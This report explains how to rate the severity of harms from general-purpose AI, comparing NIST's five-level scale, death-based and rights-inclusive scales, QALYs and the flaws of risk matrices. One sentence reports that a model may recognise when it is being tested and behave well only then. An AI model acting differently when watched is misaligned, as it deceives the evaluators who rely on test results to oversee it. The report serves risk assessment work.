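# Rating the severity of risks from general-purpose AI: impact scales, expected deaths and quality-adjusted life years

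## What a severity rating is and where the advice to count deaths comes from

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, how bad it would be and how likely it is. Engineers and security teams have done it for decades, and companies that build general-purpose AI now do it for their models. Part of a risk assessment is the severity rating, a judgement of how much damage a harm would do if it happened. Assessors usually pick a category, such as "moderate" or "high". A group of researchers at UC Berkeley has advised developers to also estimate some of the damage in numbers, as deaths or lost years of healthy life.

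### The basic terms

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, distinguish the model from the system around it, which may add a chat window or access to other software. The distinction matters for severity because a model that can only write text can cause harm in fewer ways than the same model with control of a hospital's ordering system.

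Suppose a developer is about to release a language model, and a customer has used it to build an app that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The app might tell a patient to take too much of a drug. The harm is the poisoning, not the wrong answer. Severity is how bad the poisoning would be, which depends on how many patients are poisoned and whether they feel sick for a day or die. Likelihood is the probability that the poisoning happens within a stated period, such as the first year after release.

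The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes risk as typically a function of the adverse impact an event would have and the likelihood that it occurs. NIST splits likelihood into the chance that the event starts and the chance that it then does damage. For example, the app may give wrong doses fairly often, while few patients act on them and fewer still fall ill. An estimate of likelihood includes a time period, because a 1 per cent chance per year is a different risk from a 1 per cent chance over the life of the product. If an event is almost certain to occur within the period, the assessor can instead estimate how often it will happen.

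Many frameworks use "impact", "magnitude" or "consequence" for what this report calls "severity". Security specialists also speak of the severity of a vulnerability, by which NIST means how important it is to fix. The meaning of "risk" varies too. In the international standard ISO 31000, it covers unexpected good outcomes as well as bad ones. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) uses it only for the potential for harm, as does most writing on AI safety.

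### Three things called tiers

"Tier" causes more trouble than any of these words, because people use it for classes of harm, classes of model and classes of use.

Severity levels are classes of harm, sorted by how bad the harm would be. A mild overdose, a regional power cut and an epidemic go into different levels, and NIST's 2012 scale has five, from very low to very high. Classes of model depend mainly on what a model can do. The EU AI Act has a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which Barrett and colleagues treat as roughly the same group as "frontier models", the largest and most capable of their time. Some companies define their own capability levels, which trigger safeguards as models improve. Classes of use depend on what people do with a system. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act sorted uses into unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk, and classed uses that violated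 fundamental rights as unacceptable.

In the medication app example, the developer's model may belong to the systemic-risk class, the app may count as a high-risk use, and a fatal overdose is a harm of high severity, but none of these facts implies the others. Most of what goes wrong with a very capable model is trivial. A small, old model could cause a fatal overdose through the same app. A high-risk use may go on for years without injuring anyone.

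A risk tier, properly speaking, triggers something: a duty to test, a safeguard, a ban. A band of estimated risk can do that, and so can a class of model or use. A severity level cannot do it as a measure of risk, since it leaves out how likely the harm is. (Readers of the 2012 guide will meet yet another meaning. NIST's "tiers" there are levels of an organisation, from the whole body down to a single information system.)

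### Why general-purpose models are hard to rate

Someone assessing a pacemaker knows what it is for and roughly who will wear it, but someone assessing a general-purpose model doesn't know what it will be used for or by whom. The same model may draft contracts, tutor children, write software and answer questions about medicines, and some of its users will want to do harm. It can also have abilities that the people who trained it did not expect.

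The usual remedy is to list reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses and rate the harms that each could cause. OpenAI published categories of potential misuse with its GPT-2 model in 2019, and according to Barrett and colleagues, that exercise apparently informed the company's later rules on what customers could build with GPT-3. Such a list will never be complete, but it gives assessors something definite to rate and reviewers something to check for gaps.

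Different firms also know different things about the risk. The developer knows what the model was trained on and which weaknesses have been found, while the app maker knows whether its users are frail and whether a pharmacist checks the advice, so neither can rate the overdose well alone. Barrett and colleagues want each firm to take on the parts of the assessment for which it has the information or the ability. The developer would tell its customers what they could not find out for themselves, and the customers would report faults back. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, weakens this arrangement because the developer can no longer shut down what others build with them. Its severity estimate should therefore not assume that a recall would limit the damage.

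Then there is repetition. A pharmacist who misremembers a dose endangers the customers of one shop. A model with the same false belief can repeat it to every patient in every app that relies on it, all in the same week. In their 2022 guidance Barrett and colleagues draw on work by Richard Mallah and the Future of Life Institute to describe several ways in which harm builds up like this:

- Small harms accumulate over time into a large one.
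- An event that is unlikely in any one year becomes likely over many. A 1 per cent annual chance comes to nearly 10 per cent over a decade.
- Many users or copies of a system make the same decision at once, which tests of single answers do not reveal.
- A harm stays hidden until the model meets new conditions or gains new abilities.
- A fault does damage only when something else fails too.

For a general-purpose model, then, the assessor often needs to rate the fault, including all the places where it will recur, rather than one poisoned patient.

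Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about an AI model than about a pacemaker, because the model may be able to tell whether it is being tested or in real use. Barrett and colleagues include this ability among the factors that could lead to severe harm.

### From a security manual to a count of deaths

The severity scale in the Berkeley advice began in computer security. NIST published a first manual, *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems*, in 2002 and withdrew it in favour of the 2012 guide. NIST, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies wrote the new guide to cover risks to information systems, such as hostile attacks, hardware faults and floods. They let assessors use words, numbers or a mixture, but warned that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement", since the result depends on the method, the quality of the data and the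 assessors' skill. They therefore asked assessors to state their method and give a reason for each value, so that other experts would have a better chance of reaching the same result from the same data, and the organisation could repeat the assessment later and see a trend.

A decade later, NIST was writing a framework for AI. It had said it was open to covering catastrophic risks but needed practical guidance, not high-level principles. Barrett and colleagues set out to supply that guidance in 2022 and revised their text in February 2023. They copied NIST's five impact levels almost word for word, but widened "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and added a list of factors that could make the consequences of an AI system catastrophic, such as failures across several critical services at once. Developers could use this scale, a similar one, or "quantitative impact/consequence estimates",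 for example for health and safety risks, with thresholds to turn the estimates back into categories.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (January 2023) is voluntary and applies to any sector. Its four functions are govern (policies and responsibilities), map (finding risks in their context), measure and manage. NIST divides each into categories and subcategories. Category Map 5 covers effects on people, organisations and society. Organisations rate severity under subcategory Map 5.1, which calls for them to identify and document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, including beneficial ones, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders.

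The Playbook, a companion set of suggestions, covers how to do that. Under Map 5.1, NIST suggests that organisations establish scales for measuring impact. A scale may be as simple as red, amber and green, or it may rest on simulations or econometric methods. The organisation should document its scale and apply it uniformly to all its AI systems, which is sensible, since two teams with different ideas of "red" cannot compare their results. Likelihood estimates can then inform the decision whether to deploy a system. If the organisation decides to deploy it, it can use likelihood and magnitude together to decide where to focus testing. NIST's own suggestions for Map 5.1 don't specify a number of levels or a unit of harm. The advice to count deaths comes from the 2022 Berkeley guidance, to which NIST refers readers here.

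That advice appears in version 1.1 of the Berkeley Profile, from January 2025. A NIST profile adapts the general framework to a particular setting, and this one is mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. Under Map 5.1, Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer first rate potential impacts on the 2022 scale or an equivalent, and then consider a quantitative assessment as well, for example by estimating "potential fatalities or quality-adjusted life years". A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health. In 2022, quantitative assessment was an alternative to the scale rather than a second, deeper step after it.

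The reason Barrett and colleagues give is that the numbers can show which scenarios would do "orders-of-magnitude larger" damage to public safety than others, and so help to set priorities. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The scale cannot show such differences at its upper end, because the top level has no ceiling. An epidemic that killed 30,000 people and one that killed 30 million would both rate "very high", though the second would have killed a thousand times as many people. Estimates used for this purpose can be rough. One that is wrong by a factor of three is still good enough to tell those two epidemics apart, though it would be useless for choosing between a scenario with 30 expected deaths and one with 40.

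The Profile briefly acknowledges that the method has "challenges and limitations" and refers readers to the 2012 NIST guide and to books by Granger Morgan and Max Henrion on expert judgement and the modelling of rare or novel events. Under Measure 1.1, it says more directly that numbers might not be feasible or appropriate yet for many factors. In those cases it favours qualitative methods, including human rights impact assessments and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out what dangerous things it will do. It adds that developers should not ignore a risk because it is difficult to measure, especially if it could be catastrophic. It also repeats NIST's warning against relying too much on quantitative metrics without understanding where they fail.

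Barrett and colleagues also propose deaths and QALYs only for health and safety risks. Their list of factors that could lead to severe harm includes discrimination across large groups, damage to democratic processes and the loss of jobs, and a death count would miss most of that harm. A developer that replaced its severity ratings with death estimates would be departing from both the text and the purpose of the Profile.

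NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The wording of Map 5.1 may therefore change. NIST also added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026. Barrett and colleagues expected to update the Berkeley Profile about once a year, but version 1.1 appears to be the latest.

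### The order of the work

Put together, the NIST and Berkeley guidance suggests a sequence like this for the developer in the example.

1. List the foreseeable uses and misuses of the model and the harms that could follow. The overdose goes on the list, and so does an attempt to make a biological weapon. Harms that nobody can measure yet stay on it.
2. Decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST deals with risk tolerance in Map 1.5, well before Map 5.1, and there is a good practical reason to keep that order: a limit chosen after the estimate is easy to bend to fit it.
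3. Describe each harm as a scenario, with a cause, a group of people who would suffer it and a period of time.
4. Rate the severity of each scenario on one documented scale, then estimate its likelihood and combine the two.
5. For scenarios that could kill, estimate the deaths. Check whether one rare disaster accounts for most of the total.
6. Where illness and injury matter as well as death, estimate lost health in QALYs. Set the result beside the harms that have no health unit, such as financial loss or violations of rights.
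7. Compare the results with the limits from step 2, decide whether to release the model and under which safeguards, and record the reasons. In their 2022 guidance Barrett and colleagues advise repeating the assessment at planned milestones or at regular intervals, for instance once a year, whichever comes first. A safeguard that stops working, or a jump in AI capability that nobody expected so soon, is a reason to do it earlier.

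## Rating the impact on a severity scale

Once the developer has a list of scenarios, the assessor gives each one a severity level. Barrett and colleagues' 2022 guidance offers five levels, from "very low" to "very high". The assessor considers what a scenario would do to the organisation's operations and assets, to individual people, to other organisations and to society. The definitions join these with "or", so a scenario reaches a level if it does enough harm to any one of them.

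### The five levels in words

| Level | Size of the effect | The organisation's main work | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Negligible | No separate test | No separate test |
| Low | Limited | Continues, but noticeably less well | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Continues, but significantly less well | Significant, without deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | At least one primary function stops | Deaths or serious life-threatening injuries |
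| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic effects | No separate test | No separate test |

Financial loss and damage to assets are minor at "low", significant at "moderate" and major at "high". For the medication app, a day of nausea would be low, a hospital stay moderate and a death high. Barrett and colleagues present these tests as examples, so the assessor has some discretion. An overdose that made a patient permanently deaf would not threaten the patient's life, so it is only moderate on a literal reading, though many assessors would want to rate it higher.

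In the guidance, a moderate event has a "serious" effect and does "significant" damage. Barrett and colleagues kept this wording to stay consistent with the original table, but in a footnote they recommend that NIST consider other words, so that the level would sit more evenly between "low" and "high". Their complaint is fair, because a serious injury and a severe injury are much the same thing in ordinary English, yet here "serious" marks a moderate event and "severe" a high one.

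Under "high" they added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

- Systems could fail together in several high-stakes areas, such as critical infrastructure and essential services.
- Harm could build up or repeat across a society, for example through one bias that affects a large share of the population.
- The system could have many high-impact uses or misuses that nobody intended, as a cutting-edge language model does. The same goes for a system that could help to improve the most advanced AI, for instance by writing code.
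- Someone could give the system a badly specified goal. A social media feed that maximises the time people spend on it may learn to show them extremist content.

These factors describe how a catastrophe might come about but not how big it would be. Every cutting-edge language model also has one of them by definition, so the list cannot distinguish between such models. The list is more useful earlier, as a set of prompts for writing scenarios.

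### One death is already "high"

The scale's main weakness is at the top. A single death meets the test for "high", which leaves two levels for everything from one fatal accident to human extinction. That range spans nearly ten orders of magnitude, from one death to the deaths of all eight billion people alive.

The line between "high" and "very high" is also unclear, because "very high" depends on the number of severe effects, not their size, and the definitions leave open whether two deaths count as one effect or two. On one reading, a single fatal overdose that also bankrupted the app maker would have two severe effects and rate "very high", while a fire that killed forty people would have one and rate "high".

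Three of the five levels on NIST's scale are for events that kill nobody. That suits computer security, where most incidents cause no deaths, but rating AI catastrophes requires finer distinctions between events that do kill people. NIST's scores don't add this detail because they only rank the levels. On the shorter of its two scoring ranges, "high" is 8 and "very high" is 10, but this doesn't mean that a "very high" event does a quarter more harm than a "high" one.

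NIST expects organisations to adapt the scale by adding their own examples to the levels and setting the break points between scores. A developer could therefore keep the five level names, define "very high" as starting at, say, 100 deaths, and record the estimated number of deaths beside each rating.

### Levels that begin at a number of deaths

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) defines six Harm Severity Levels, each starting at a specified number of deaths. The paper, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapts a method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace.

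The upper ends of the levels come from a formula that uses the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and so on. If F(k) is the kth number in the sequence, then

upper end of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7), rounded.

The eighth number in the sequence is 21, so the lowest level has an upper limit of about 21 deaths. Each later level's upper limit is the previous level's limit multiplied by the next number in the sequence.

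| Level | Starts at (deaths) | Upper end from the formula | Reference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 21 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | 21 × 34 = 714 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | 714 × 55 = 39,270 | The 9/11 attacks |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030 | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320 | The Second World War |
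| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 503,284,320 × 233 = about 117 billion | A third world war |

Each product, once rounded, matches the published start of the next level. Only the last product, 117 billion, is meaningless, because it is many times the number of people alive.

The ratio between each level's threshold and the next also grows. "Tragic" starts at 20 times as many deaths as the level below it, and "globally catastrophic" starts at about 143 times as many as the level below that one. Wisakanto and colleagues write that this growth reflects how the effects of AI can spread through society, from a local incident to a threat to civilisation. They also say they chose the starting point in the sequence to give the levels practical sizes. The formula is therefore a convenient way to draw the lines, and we can learn little from it about how disasters grow. Multiplying by fifty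 at each level would produce a similar scale.

The table of levels also has rows for money, international conflict, economic damage, lost jobs, the environment and social disorder. Two of its entries look like misprints. Financial damage starts at $10 million, $200 million and $7 billion for the lowest three levels, which is $10 million per death. At the same rate, "devastating" would start at $400 billion, but the table gives $40 billion. In the row for jobs, the number of people out of work for a year or more rises from 300 to 12 million over four levels and then drops to 15,000 at "extreme", where the pattern would give about a billion. Anyone who adopts the table should correct these entries first, because as printed, the closure of a few large factories could count as "extreme".

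The reference example of a pandemic worse than Covid-19, listed under "extreme", is also confusing because it suggests that Covid-19 itself belongs at a lower level. Covid-19's official death toll is about 7 million, twice the 3.5 million at which "extreme" starts. When an example and a number conflict, the assessor should go by the number.

The scale also has no row for violations of rights or for injuries that people survive, so most of the poisonings that the medication app might cause would not appear on it.

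### A scale that includes rights and democracy

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues needed a scale that 272 experts could apply to 24 very different risks. They adapted one from two earlier sources. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), written by Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase and published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies the kinds of harm that AI does but leaves severity to later versions. The other source is a set of severity scales published in 2024 by Simon Mylius, a researcher on AI incidents. The adapted scale has five levels and covers ten kinds of harm, four of which are shown here.

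| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Rights | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor inconvenience at most | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant or severe restrictions on thousands of people | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major or widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
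| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations or near-total suppression, up to millions of people | Institutions break down and authoritarians take over |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Complete loss of rights for millions across continents | Democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes permanent |

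This scale can rate illnesses from which patients recover, as well as harms that have no natural unit, but it has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" into which a loss of $50 billion would fall. Saeri and colleagues explain that "catastrophic" originally began at $10 billion. They piloted the scale with six experts, who thought aloud as they used it, and found that this threshold was too low because some risks already cost more than that every year. They raised it to $100 billion, which left the gap.

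"Casualties" is a poor choice of word because it often includes the wounded. If a bomb kills 90 people and injures 500, the event is "substantial" if only deaths count and "severe" if injuries count too. "A threat to humanity's existence" is also a problem because it describes a possibility more than an outcome. An assessor who gives the top rating to something that might lead to extinction is including likelihood in a rating that should cover only severity.

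The hardest question is whether the entries in one row are equally bad. Saeri and colleagues concede that they may not be, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The same doubt applies to the lower rows. Election interference is rated "minor", alongside a broken leg or the loss of a few hundred thousand dollars, and many people would reject that. Saeri and colleagues think agreeing on better anchors would take a separate expert study.

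### Three events on the three scales

| Event | Barrett and colleagues | Wisakanto and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | High | Level 1 of 6, marginal but non-trivial | Level 3 of 5, substantial |
| An attack that kills 500 people | Very high if each death is a separate effect, otherwise high | Level 2 of 6, tragic | Level 4 of 5, severe |
| A pandemic that kills 5 million people | Very high | Level 5 of 6, extreme | Level 5 of 5, catastrophic |

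These ratings use deaths alone. In practice the attack would probably also cause financial loss and disruption, which could raise its level.

Different scales label the same death "high", "marginal but non-trivial" or "substantial", so an assessment should state which scale it uses and define the levels. Readers also can't convert a rating from one scale to another by its position. Level 4 of 5 in the scale by Saeri and colleagues starts at 100 deaths, while level 4 of 6 in the scale by Wisakanto and colleagues starts at 40,000.

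Changing the number of deaths shows how finely each scale distinguishes death tolls. If the attack killed 500,000 people instead of 500, it would move from "tragic" to "devastating" on the six-level scale, but it would still be "severe" on the scale that includes rights and democracy. If the pandemic killed 400 million people instead of 5 million, its rating would not change on any of the three scales.

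### How many levels, and how wide

A scale that runs from one death to the whole human population covers a range of about eight billion to one. If every level spans the same factor, that factor is nearly 100 with five levels and about 45 with six. One level for each order of magnitude would require ten levels. More levels separate more events, but they only help if the estimates are precise enough. If an assessor can say only that an attack would kill between 100 and 10,000 people, a ten-level scale will make the estimate look more exact than it is.

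NIST allows organisations to use different scales for different cases. They might rate impact in words for a system that could do little harm, and use the most fine-grained scores for one that could do a lot. The same approach would work for AI.

Equal steps give the same relative precision at every level. Steps that grow, as in the Fibonacci scale, make the levels narrower for small accidents, where there is more data, and wider for disasters, where estimates are rougher. This is reasonable when people have to rate by judgement, but it suits priority-setting less well because the largest differences in harm fall within a single level. For example, 4 million deaths and 400 million deaths are both rated "Extreme".

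Different measures of harm can also rise at different rates within one scale. In the scale by Saeri and colleagues, financial losses rise a hundredfold from level to level until the gap near the top. Deaths rise a hundredfold from "substantial" to "severe" and then ten-thousandfold to "catastrophic", so one death corresponds to less money at the top level.

If the severity levels are defined by numbers, someone can check a rating after the event by counting the dead. Words are still necessary for harms that nobody can count in one unit, such as the breakdown of a court system. Descriptions in words work better with examples of real events, so Wisakanto and colleagues list some for every level. They also give sample scenarios for many kinds of AI ability, including harm that an AI does because it is very capable and harm that it does by making mistakes.

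### Whose harm counts, and over what period

The Berkeley guidance has companies rate harm to themselves on the same scale as harm to everyone else. It rates both a "major financial loss" to the developer and the death of a member of the public as "high". Whether a loss is major also depends on the size of the firm. Suppose the medication app puts twenty patients in hospital, all of whom recover, and the lawsuits ruin the app maker. The harm to the patients is "moderate", but the harm to the company is "high". If the record shows only the higher rating, a reader may mistake it for a measure of danger to the public. It is better to rate the two harms separately and base safety decisions only on the rating for harm to the public.

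Barrett and colleagues ask developers to look at groups within the public that are vulnerable to disproportionate harm, but a severity level doesn't show who is harmed. A thousand deaths among kidney patients and a thousand deaths spread across a country get the same rating, so the assessor has to note the difference beside the level. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their scale leaves out animals and AI systems. They omitted the ratings for one of their 24 risks, which concerned the welfare of AI systems, from their main charts because the experts had found the scale so hard to apply.

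A severity rating can depend on the period it covers, because small harms add up. If the medication app causes one death a month, each death is "marginal but non-trivial" on the six-level scale, and so are the first year's twelve deaths taken together. The 24 deaths after two years are "tragic". Both ratings are correct, so an assessment has to say whether it rates one event or everything that happens within a given period. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors write down the period at the start, and give one year and five years as examples. Barrett and colleagues recommend looking beyond the next year when the stakes are high or the system is very powerful, and asking which impacts would grow if the system stayed in use for a long time.

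The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each reported incident on a five-level scale for 13 kinds of harm. Because it rates incidents one at a time, it does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. For a general-purpose model, it is usually better to rate the total harm over the period.

### The typical outcome or the worst credible one

One scenario can have outcomes of different severity, so the assessor has to decide which to rate. Suppose that of every 100 patients who take a wrong dose on the app's advice, 90 feel sick for a day, nine go to hospital and one dies. On the Berkeley scale, the typical outcome is "low" and the worst is "high".

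Official advice tends to emphasize the worst outcomes. The NIST template has a column for the "maximum impact" of each type of harm, and Barrett and colleagues tell developers to consider extreme scenarios as well as the most likely ones. This makes sense because on most days nothing bad happens, so an assessor who rated only typical outcomes would call nearly every AI system harmless.

Rating only the worst outcome fails in a different way. Someone can always imagine a general-purpose model helping to start an epidemic, and if every such scenario counts, every model gets the top rating and the scale no longer distinguishes between them. A workable rule is to count an outcome as credible only if the assessor can describe each step leading to it and give a reason to think each step is possible, and if the outcome meets a minimum likelihood that the organisation set in advance.

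The severity and likelihood in a risk rating must refer to the same outcome. Suppose 100 patients take the wrong dose and one of them dies. If the assessor combines the severity of death with the likelihood of taking the wrong dose, the estimated risk of death will be 100 times too high.

Recording several outcomes is safer. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors give one scenario more than one severity level, each with its own likelihood. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide 100 points among the five levels. In the example of the wrong doses, an expert would put 90 points on "negligible", nine on "minor" and one on "substantial", so a reader could see both the usual result and the rare one.

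When an outcome does several kinds of harm, the assessor needs a rule for choosing between their severity levels. MIT FutureTech, which ran the expert study, told its experts to use the highest level that applied. This rule is simple and cautious, but it gives great influence to the column with the lowest threshold. A stock market error that cost investors $150 billion and killed nobody would be rated "catastrophic", like a pandemic with more than a million deaths.

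Teams also need a rule for combining their members' estimates. In the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, members first make their own estimates, then compare their reasoning where the estimates are far apart, and finally keep the highest remaining estimate to avoid underestimating the risk. But a larger team will tend to produce a higher maximum, even if its members are no more worried on average, so the ratings of two risks are only comparable if they come from teams of similar size.

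### Do different raters agree?

There is little evidence on how consistently people rate severity, but it suggests that they often disagree. Curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, have often given the same past incident different severity ratings because they had incomplete information. Ratings of future harms vary more. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts' average ratings clustered around "substantial", but that the experts disagreed sharply about how many points to put on "catastrophic", so agreement was weakest on the outcomes that matter most to a developer worried about disasters.

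That result doesn't show that the scale is at fault, because the experts were also predicting the future, and two people who understood "catastrophic" in the same way could still disagree about how likely it was. Saeri and colleagues mention that some experts may also have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss because it is easy to count, and that others may have imagined a different route to the same level. The scale was more clearly at fault in the question about the welfare of AI systems. The scale had no column for harm to an AI, so experts were told to adapt the one for human rights, and several commented that their ratings reflected confusion about the question.

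A single AI model can also do all the rating. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a language model to rate the severity of incidents reported in the AI Incident Database, and the MIT AI Risk Repository uses the same approach for its tracker. This removes differences between human raters, but the model cannot supply facts that a report leaves out. If it misapplies a severity level, it may repeat the error in thousands of reports.

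Specialists who reviewed the method of Wisakanto and colleagues suggested that assessors do practice exercises before they start. A developer can also use such an exercise to test its scale, by having several colleagues independently rate the same dozen written scenarios, some of them based on real accidents. Where the ratings differ, the colleagues should find out whether they disagree about the facts, which calls for more research, or about what the scale's words mean, which calls for a better definition or another example.

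High agreement in such a test is not enough, because assessors can easily agree when the levels are wide. If one assessor expected 150 deaths from an attack and another expected 900,000, both would rate it "severe" on the scale by Saeri and colleagues. Assessors should therefore write down the numbers they had in mind as well as the level.

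## Combining severity with likelihood

To decide which scenarios to deal with first, an assessor needs to know how likely each one is as well as how severe. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid with severity levels along one side, likelihood levels along the other and a risk rating in each cell. According to Pickering's *Risk matrices*, people use them to express how large a risk is, to rank risks and propose action, to justify a proposal, and to check whether a safeguard has helped. A common shortcut is to skip the grid, number the levels from 1 to 5 and multiply severity by likelihood, so a scenario with severity 4 and likelihood 2 scores 8.

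### NIST's grid and its numbers

NIST does not multiply. In the 2012 guide, assessors look up the risk rating in a grid. High and very high likelihood lead to the same ratings, so they share a column here:

| Impact | Likelihood very low | Likelihood low | Likelihood moderate | Likelihood high or very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low |
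| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| High | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Very high | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |

NIST also assigns numbers to the levels, on one scale from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 10. It uses the same numbers for impact and likelihood. For accidents, as opposed to attacks, it also states how often an event at each likelihood level happens.

| Level | Long range | Short range | Frequency of an accident |
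|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0–4 | 0 | Less than once in 10 years |
| Low | 5–20 | 2 | Between once in 10 years and once a year |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 5 | 1 to 10 times a year |
| High | 80–95 | 8 | 10 to 100 times a year |
| Very high | 96–100 | 10 | More than 100 times a year |

The scores in the long range are not percentages. An accident of "low" likelihood scores 5 to 20, but the chance of at least one such accident in a year is roughly 10 to 63 per cent. NIST calls these numbers semi-quantitative, meaning they do not keep their values and meanings in other contexts. They are useful for showing that one risk is near the top of its level and another near the bottom. Multiplying the short scores would give absurd results. The lowest level scores zero, so human extinction at very low likelihood would score 10 × 0 = 0.

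The look-up grid avoids that, but it handles rare disasters badly. The assessor first uses a separate grid to combine the likelihood that an event happens with the likelihood that it then does harm. An accident expected less than once in ten years gets a combined likelihood of "low" at most, so its risk rating is "moderate" at most, however many people it would kill. It makes no difference whether the accident is expected once in eleven years or once in ten thousand. A fault that sends a few patients to hospital several times a year can get the same rating.

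The separate grid also produces an impossible result. Suppose an accident has a moderate likelihood and is almost certain to do harm if it happens. NIST's grid rates the combined likelihood "high", but harmful accidents can't be more common than accidents overall. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, a post from an industry body, proposes new cells based on multiplying the ends of the numerical ranges and taking the midpoint, which gives "moderate" for this accident. NIST explains in a footnote that its likelihoods are scores that assessors assign from evidence and judgement, not likelihoods in the strict sense. This makes the grid harder to refute, but it also means that nobody can convert a "high" into an expected number of victims.

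### Why level numbers cannot be multiplied

Level numbers form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Deaths and probabilities are on ratio scales, where zero means none and twenty is twice ten. Pickering points out that multiplying likelihood by consequence is meaningful when both are on ratio scales.

Multiplying severity by likelihood can rank risks differently depending on which numbers label the levels. A sound method would give the same ranking every time, because any increasing set of numbers labels the levels of an ordinal scale equally well. Suppose one risk has low severity and very high likelihood, and another is moderate on both. With levels numbered 1 to 5, the first scores 2 × 5 = 10 and the second 3 × 3 = 9, so the first ranks higher. With NIST's short scores, the first scores 2 × 10 = 20 and the second 5 × 5 = 25, so the second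 ranks higher.

Averages have the same defect. If two assessors rate one scenario "low" and "very high", and another "moderate" and "high", both scenarios average 3.5 on the scale from 1 to 5. With NIST's short scores, the averages are 6 and 6.5, so the second scenario looks worse.

Multiplying severity and likelihood levels can mislead even when the levels have numerical definitions. Suppose each severity level means ten times as many deaths as the one below, and each likelihood level is ten times as probable as the one below. If a scenario moves up one level in severity and down one in likelihood, its expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) stay the same, but the product of its levels can change. Levels 3 and 3 score 9, levels 2 and 4 score 8, and levels 1 and 5 score 5. The assessor should add the levels instead, which gives 6 every time, because each factor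 of ten raises a level number by one.

Wisakanto and colleagues pair their Harm Severity Levels with likelihood levels a factor of ten apart and map each pair to a risk level from 0 to 9. Their severity levels are wider than a factor of ten, so multiplying the level numbers instead would cause a larger error than it would with levels a factor of ten apart. The likelihood levels would also be distorted. If level 2 is 0.1 per cent a year and level 4 is 10 per cent, multiplying the level numbers would treat level 4 as twice as likely as level 2, when it is a hundred times as likely.

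| | Severity 2, likelihood 4 | Severity 4, likelihood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 × 4 = 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Deaths if it happens | 20 to 700 | 40,000 to 3.5 million |
| Probability per year | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2 to 70 | 40 to 3,500 |

The scores are equal, but the rarer event has 20 times as many expected deaths at the bottom of the ranges and 50 times as many at the top. Adding the levels also produces a tie, at 6. One step up in severity multiplies the deaths by 20 to 143, while one step up in likelihood multiplies the probability by only ten. To compare the two risks, the assessor has to use the death tolls and probabilities that the levels represent.

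### Cox's proofs

A risk matrix can misrank risks even if nobody multiplies the severity and likelihood scores. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, fewer than one in ten). One reason is "range compression", in which very different risks get the same rating.

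Cox also worked out which matrices would at least be consistent. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), goes through the argument. Probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, and the true size of a risk is one multiplied by the other. Red cells have the highest rating and green cells the lowest. Cox sets three requirements:

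- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small rise in probability and impact cannot take a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour, at least at the red and green ends.

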